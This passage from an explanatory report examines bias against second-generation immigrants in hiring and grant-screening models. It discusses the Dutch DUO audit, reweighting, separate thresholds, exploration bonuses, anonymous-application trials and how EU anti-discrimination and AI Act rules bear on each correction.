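If students of different backgrounds in the same cluster were equally likely to get the high-risk label, these figures would imply that DUO labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background high-risk, compared with 18% of other students. This is a rough estimate, because students' features also vary within each cluster.

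The clusters alone could not have shown this difference. Any rule that singles out some people will produce clusters with high and low scores, and the students in the high-scoring cluster might have shared only their type of education. The last column of the table required the totals from Statistics Netherlands. In a country without such statistics, an auditor could use the method to find which applicants to look at more closely, but not to find out whether they were more likely to have immigrant parents.

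The calculation with totals would also be hard to repeat for most hiring models. A model with dozens of features can have far more combinations of feature values than applicants, so nearly every group would be too small for the statistics office to publish. The company could instead give the office each applicant's score and ask for average scores by origin, provided that national law allowed the office to link the scores to its data on origin.

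The audit also could not determine how often the scores were wrong for each group. DUO knew whether a grant was improper for only the 3,179 students it had checked individually, out of nearly 300,000 in the 2014 and 2019 data, so this is another case of selective labels. The figures do not isolate the second generation either, because Statistics Netherlands counted a student as having a non-European background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

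### Deleting origin and reweighting past cases

The simplest correction is to remove origin from the features, as the Flemish employment service did. This stops a model from using origin directly, but the earlier calculations suggest that even one proxy can preserve much of the penalty. DUO's rule, which was used in practice, never included origin, yet three ordinary facts about a student were enough to produce a large difference by origin.

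Reweighting, one of the corrections from the Austrian reconstruction, gives each past applicant the weight

weight = expected number of such cases / actual number of such cases

The expected number of hires from each group is how many there would be if employers had hired both groups at the same rate. In Case A, managers hired 25% of 1,000 majority applicants and 17.5% of 1,000 second-generation applicants, so they hired 425 of the 2,000, or 21.25%. At that rate, they would have hired 212.5 people from each group.

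| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, hired | 175 | 212.5 | 1.21 |
| Second generation, not hired | 825 | 787.5 | 0.95 |
| Majority, hired | 250 | 212.5 | 0.85 |
| Majority, not hired | 750 | 787.5 | 1.05 |

The training program then multiplies the error for each person by their weight, so a wrong prediction about a hired second-generation applicant counts about 1.4 times as much as the same mistake about a hired majority applicant.

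In Case A this works perfectly, even if the model uses home language. The weighted hiring rate is 21.25% both for people who speak another language at home and for everyone else, so home language no longer affects the score. This works only because the managers discarded second-generation applications regardless of home language.

Suppose instead that they discriminated only against second-generation applicants who listed another home language, hiring 15.6% of them and 25% of everyone else. Each group's overall hiring rate would be the same as before. A model that uses home language would then score the second generation 5.8 points lower on average, and reweighting would reduce the difference to about 2.5 points. Reweighting makes the two groups' average outcomes equal, but it leaves a difference within the second generation that home language still predicts. This could be one reason reweighting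 only partly closed the difference between women and men in the Austrian reconstruction.

The method also assumes that the groups should have had the same hiring rate. If they applied for different jobs or differed in relevant qualifications, part of the gap in hiring rates would have existed without discrimination, and the weights would remove that part too. A developer can calculate weights separately for people with similar qualifications, but each calculation then uses fewer cases.

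Above all, the developer has to know which group each past applicant belongs to. Using citizenship instead could make matters worse. If employers had hired citizens more often than foreigners, each hired citizen would get a weight below 1, including second-generation citizens, whose successful applications should count for more.

### Separate thresholds and better labels

An employer can also leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. Suppose it interviews everyone who scores at least 60, and an audit finds that biased labels have lowered second-generation applicants' scores by an average of five points. Lowering their threshold to 55 would offset this exactly if every applicant had lost five points. If the bias affected only some of them, the lower threshold would also help applicants who had lost nothing, and it might still be too high for those who had lost ten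 points.

In the Austrian reconstruction, separate adjustments produced the smallest difference between women and men, but also the least accurate predictions. They require the organisation to know every new applicant's origin, whereas reweighting requires only the origins of past applicants.

Training a model to predict a different outcome can remove a cause of the bias without using anyone's origin in the model. The strongest evidence comes from the British lender. Predicting long-run profit instead of early default would have removed the bias against immigrants there, but this is an estimate and concerns expensive short-term loans.

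The better label depends on how the employer discriminated, as Cases A, B and C showed, and ratings of past employees alone are not enough to determine this. One way to find out is to interview some of the people the model would normally reject.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li, Raymond and Bergman built this idea into the ranking itself. The bonus that their model adds for uncertainty works roughly as follows:

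ranking score = predicted chance of success + *k* × uncertainty of the prediction

The number *k* determines how much an employer values learning. Suppose *k* is 2 and the uncertainty is the standard error of a group's past success rate. An employer has hired 30% of the 400 people it interviewed with a familiar background and 26% of the 25 it interviewed with an unusual background. The standard errors are 2.3 and 8.8 points. Adding twice the standard error to each success rate gives ranking scores of 34.6 and 43.5. The employer therefore interviews more people with the unusual background, although their past success rate is lower.

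If the employer eventually interviews 400 of them as well and still hires 26%, their standard error falls to 2.2 points and their ranking score to 30.4. They no longer rank first, but the employer now has good evidence for its estimate. If the first 25 had been unlucky and the real rate were 35%, the employer would have discovered that from the additional interviews.

In simulations, the bonus greatly increased the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected, but the estimated hiring rate was somewhat lower than with a conventional model. The approach could suit the second generation in countries such as Italy and Spain, where employers have few adult members of that group to learn from.

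Additional interviews produce useful labels only if the interviewers are fair. If they reject good second-generation candidates, the new data will reduce the model's uncertainty around an estimate that is too low. The simulations also covered professional jobs at only one company.

### Trials of anonymous applications

Anonymous applications are meant to keep bias out of hiring records. The employer hides the applicant's name and other personal details during the first selection, so a recruiter cannot respond to a Turkish or Arab name. If the name was the main reason for unequal treatment, a model trained on those shortlists would have less bias to learn.

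In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (2012), Åslund and Nordström Skans studied hiring for city administration jobs in Gothenburg, Sweden, where some districts had tried anonymous applications. They found that the procedure increased the chances of an interview for women and for people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but the second group saw no clear increase. Interviewers could see who the applicants were, so some of the unequal treatment may have happened at that stage instead.

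The French public employment service ran a larger trial, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon describe in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). The service randomly sent volunteer firms either anonymous or ordinary CVs. Minority candidates, who here included immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods, were less likely to get an interview when the CVs were anonymous.

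Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. The firms that volunteered tended to treat minority candidates well already, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Recruiters who knew that a candidate belonged to a minority also seem to have been more forgiving of weaknesses in the CV, such as a gap in employment. Without the name, they judged the gap as they would anyone else's.

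The French trial does not show that anonymous applications would backfire at firms that discriminate, because those firms were less likely to take part. The two trials suggest that the effect depends on how employers would have used the information. A rule that every employer had to follow might produce different results, but it would still not hide a home language, a district or volunteering for a cultural association unless someone removed those details too.

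Anonymity also makes monitoring harder, because an employer that never records applicants' origins cannot tell whether the procedure helped. To find out, it would have to keep the information in a separate file that recruiters cannot open, and use it only for testing.

### Corrections that European law may restrict

The legal risk of a correction depends largely on when it uses a person's origin.

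| Correction | Where it uses origin | Likely legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting origin | Only in testing | Indirect discrimination through proxies remains possible |
| Reweighting | In the training data | Strict conditions on sensitive data |
| Separate thresholds | In each decision | Direct discrimination, unless an exception applies |
| Another label | Only in testing | Little, if the new label has a good justification |
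| Credit for uncertainty | In each decision, if origin is a feature | Similar to separate thresholds if so |
| Anonymous applications | Only in testing | Little, but the employer can no longer favour a disadvantaged group |

Separate thresholds are the clearest problem. In the example above, a second-generation applicant with a score of 57 gets an interview, but a majority applicant with the same score does not. The majority applicant could complain of direct discrimination, and the employer could not defend the rule merely by showing it had a good purpose.

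The Race Equality Directive allows member states to adopt "positive action", meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Whether a private employer can use separate thresholds therefore depends partly on national law. The EU's Court of Justice has mostly dealt with positive action in cases about women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women where they were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him.

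If the court reasoned the same way about ethnic origin, a fixed lower threshold for hiring would be open to legal challenge because it works automatically. Deliberately interviewing more second-generation candidates might be easier to defend. In *Badeck* (2000), the court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in areas where they were under-represented, because an interview did not guarantee them the job.

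Reweighting is harder to classify. The finished model applies one formula to everybody without needing to know a new applicant's origin, so two people with the same file get the same score. A majority applicant could still object that the developer chose the weights because of origin, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this question. The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for bias correction supports the developer's position on data protection, but it does not determine whether the resulting hiring decisions are lawful under the Race Equality Directive.

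The AI Act permits the use of individual data on ethnic origin only if other data would not be enough. If a statistics office can provide totals like those in the Dutch audit, a developer may therefore have to test the model with them before asking applicants where their parents were born. Totals might be enough to detect a difference, but the reweighting described above requires the origin of each past applicant. Parents' birthplace alone may not always be sensitive data. The Danish judgment held that it does not establish a person's ethnic origin, but that case concerned discrimination law, and a cautious employer would probably still treat parents' birthplace as sensitive.
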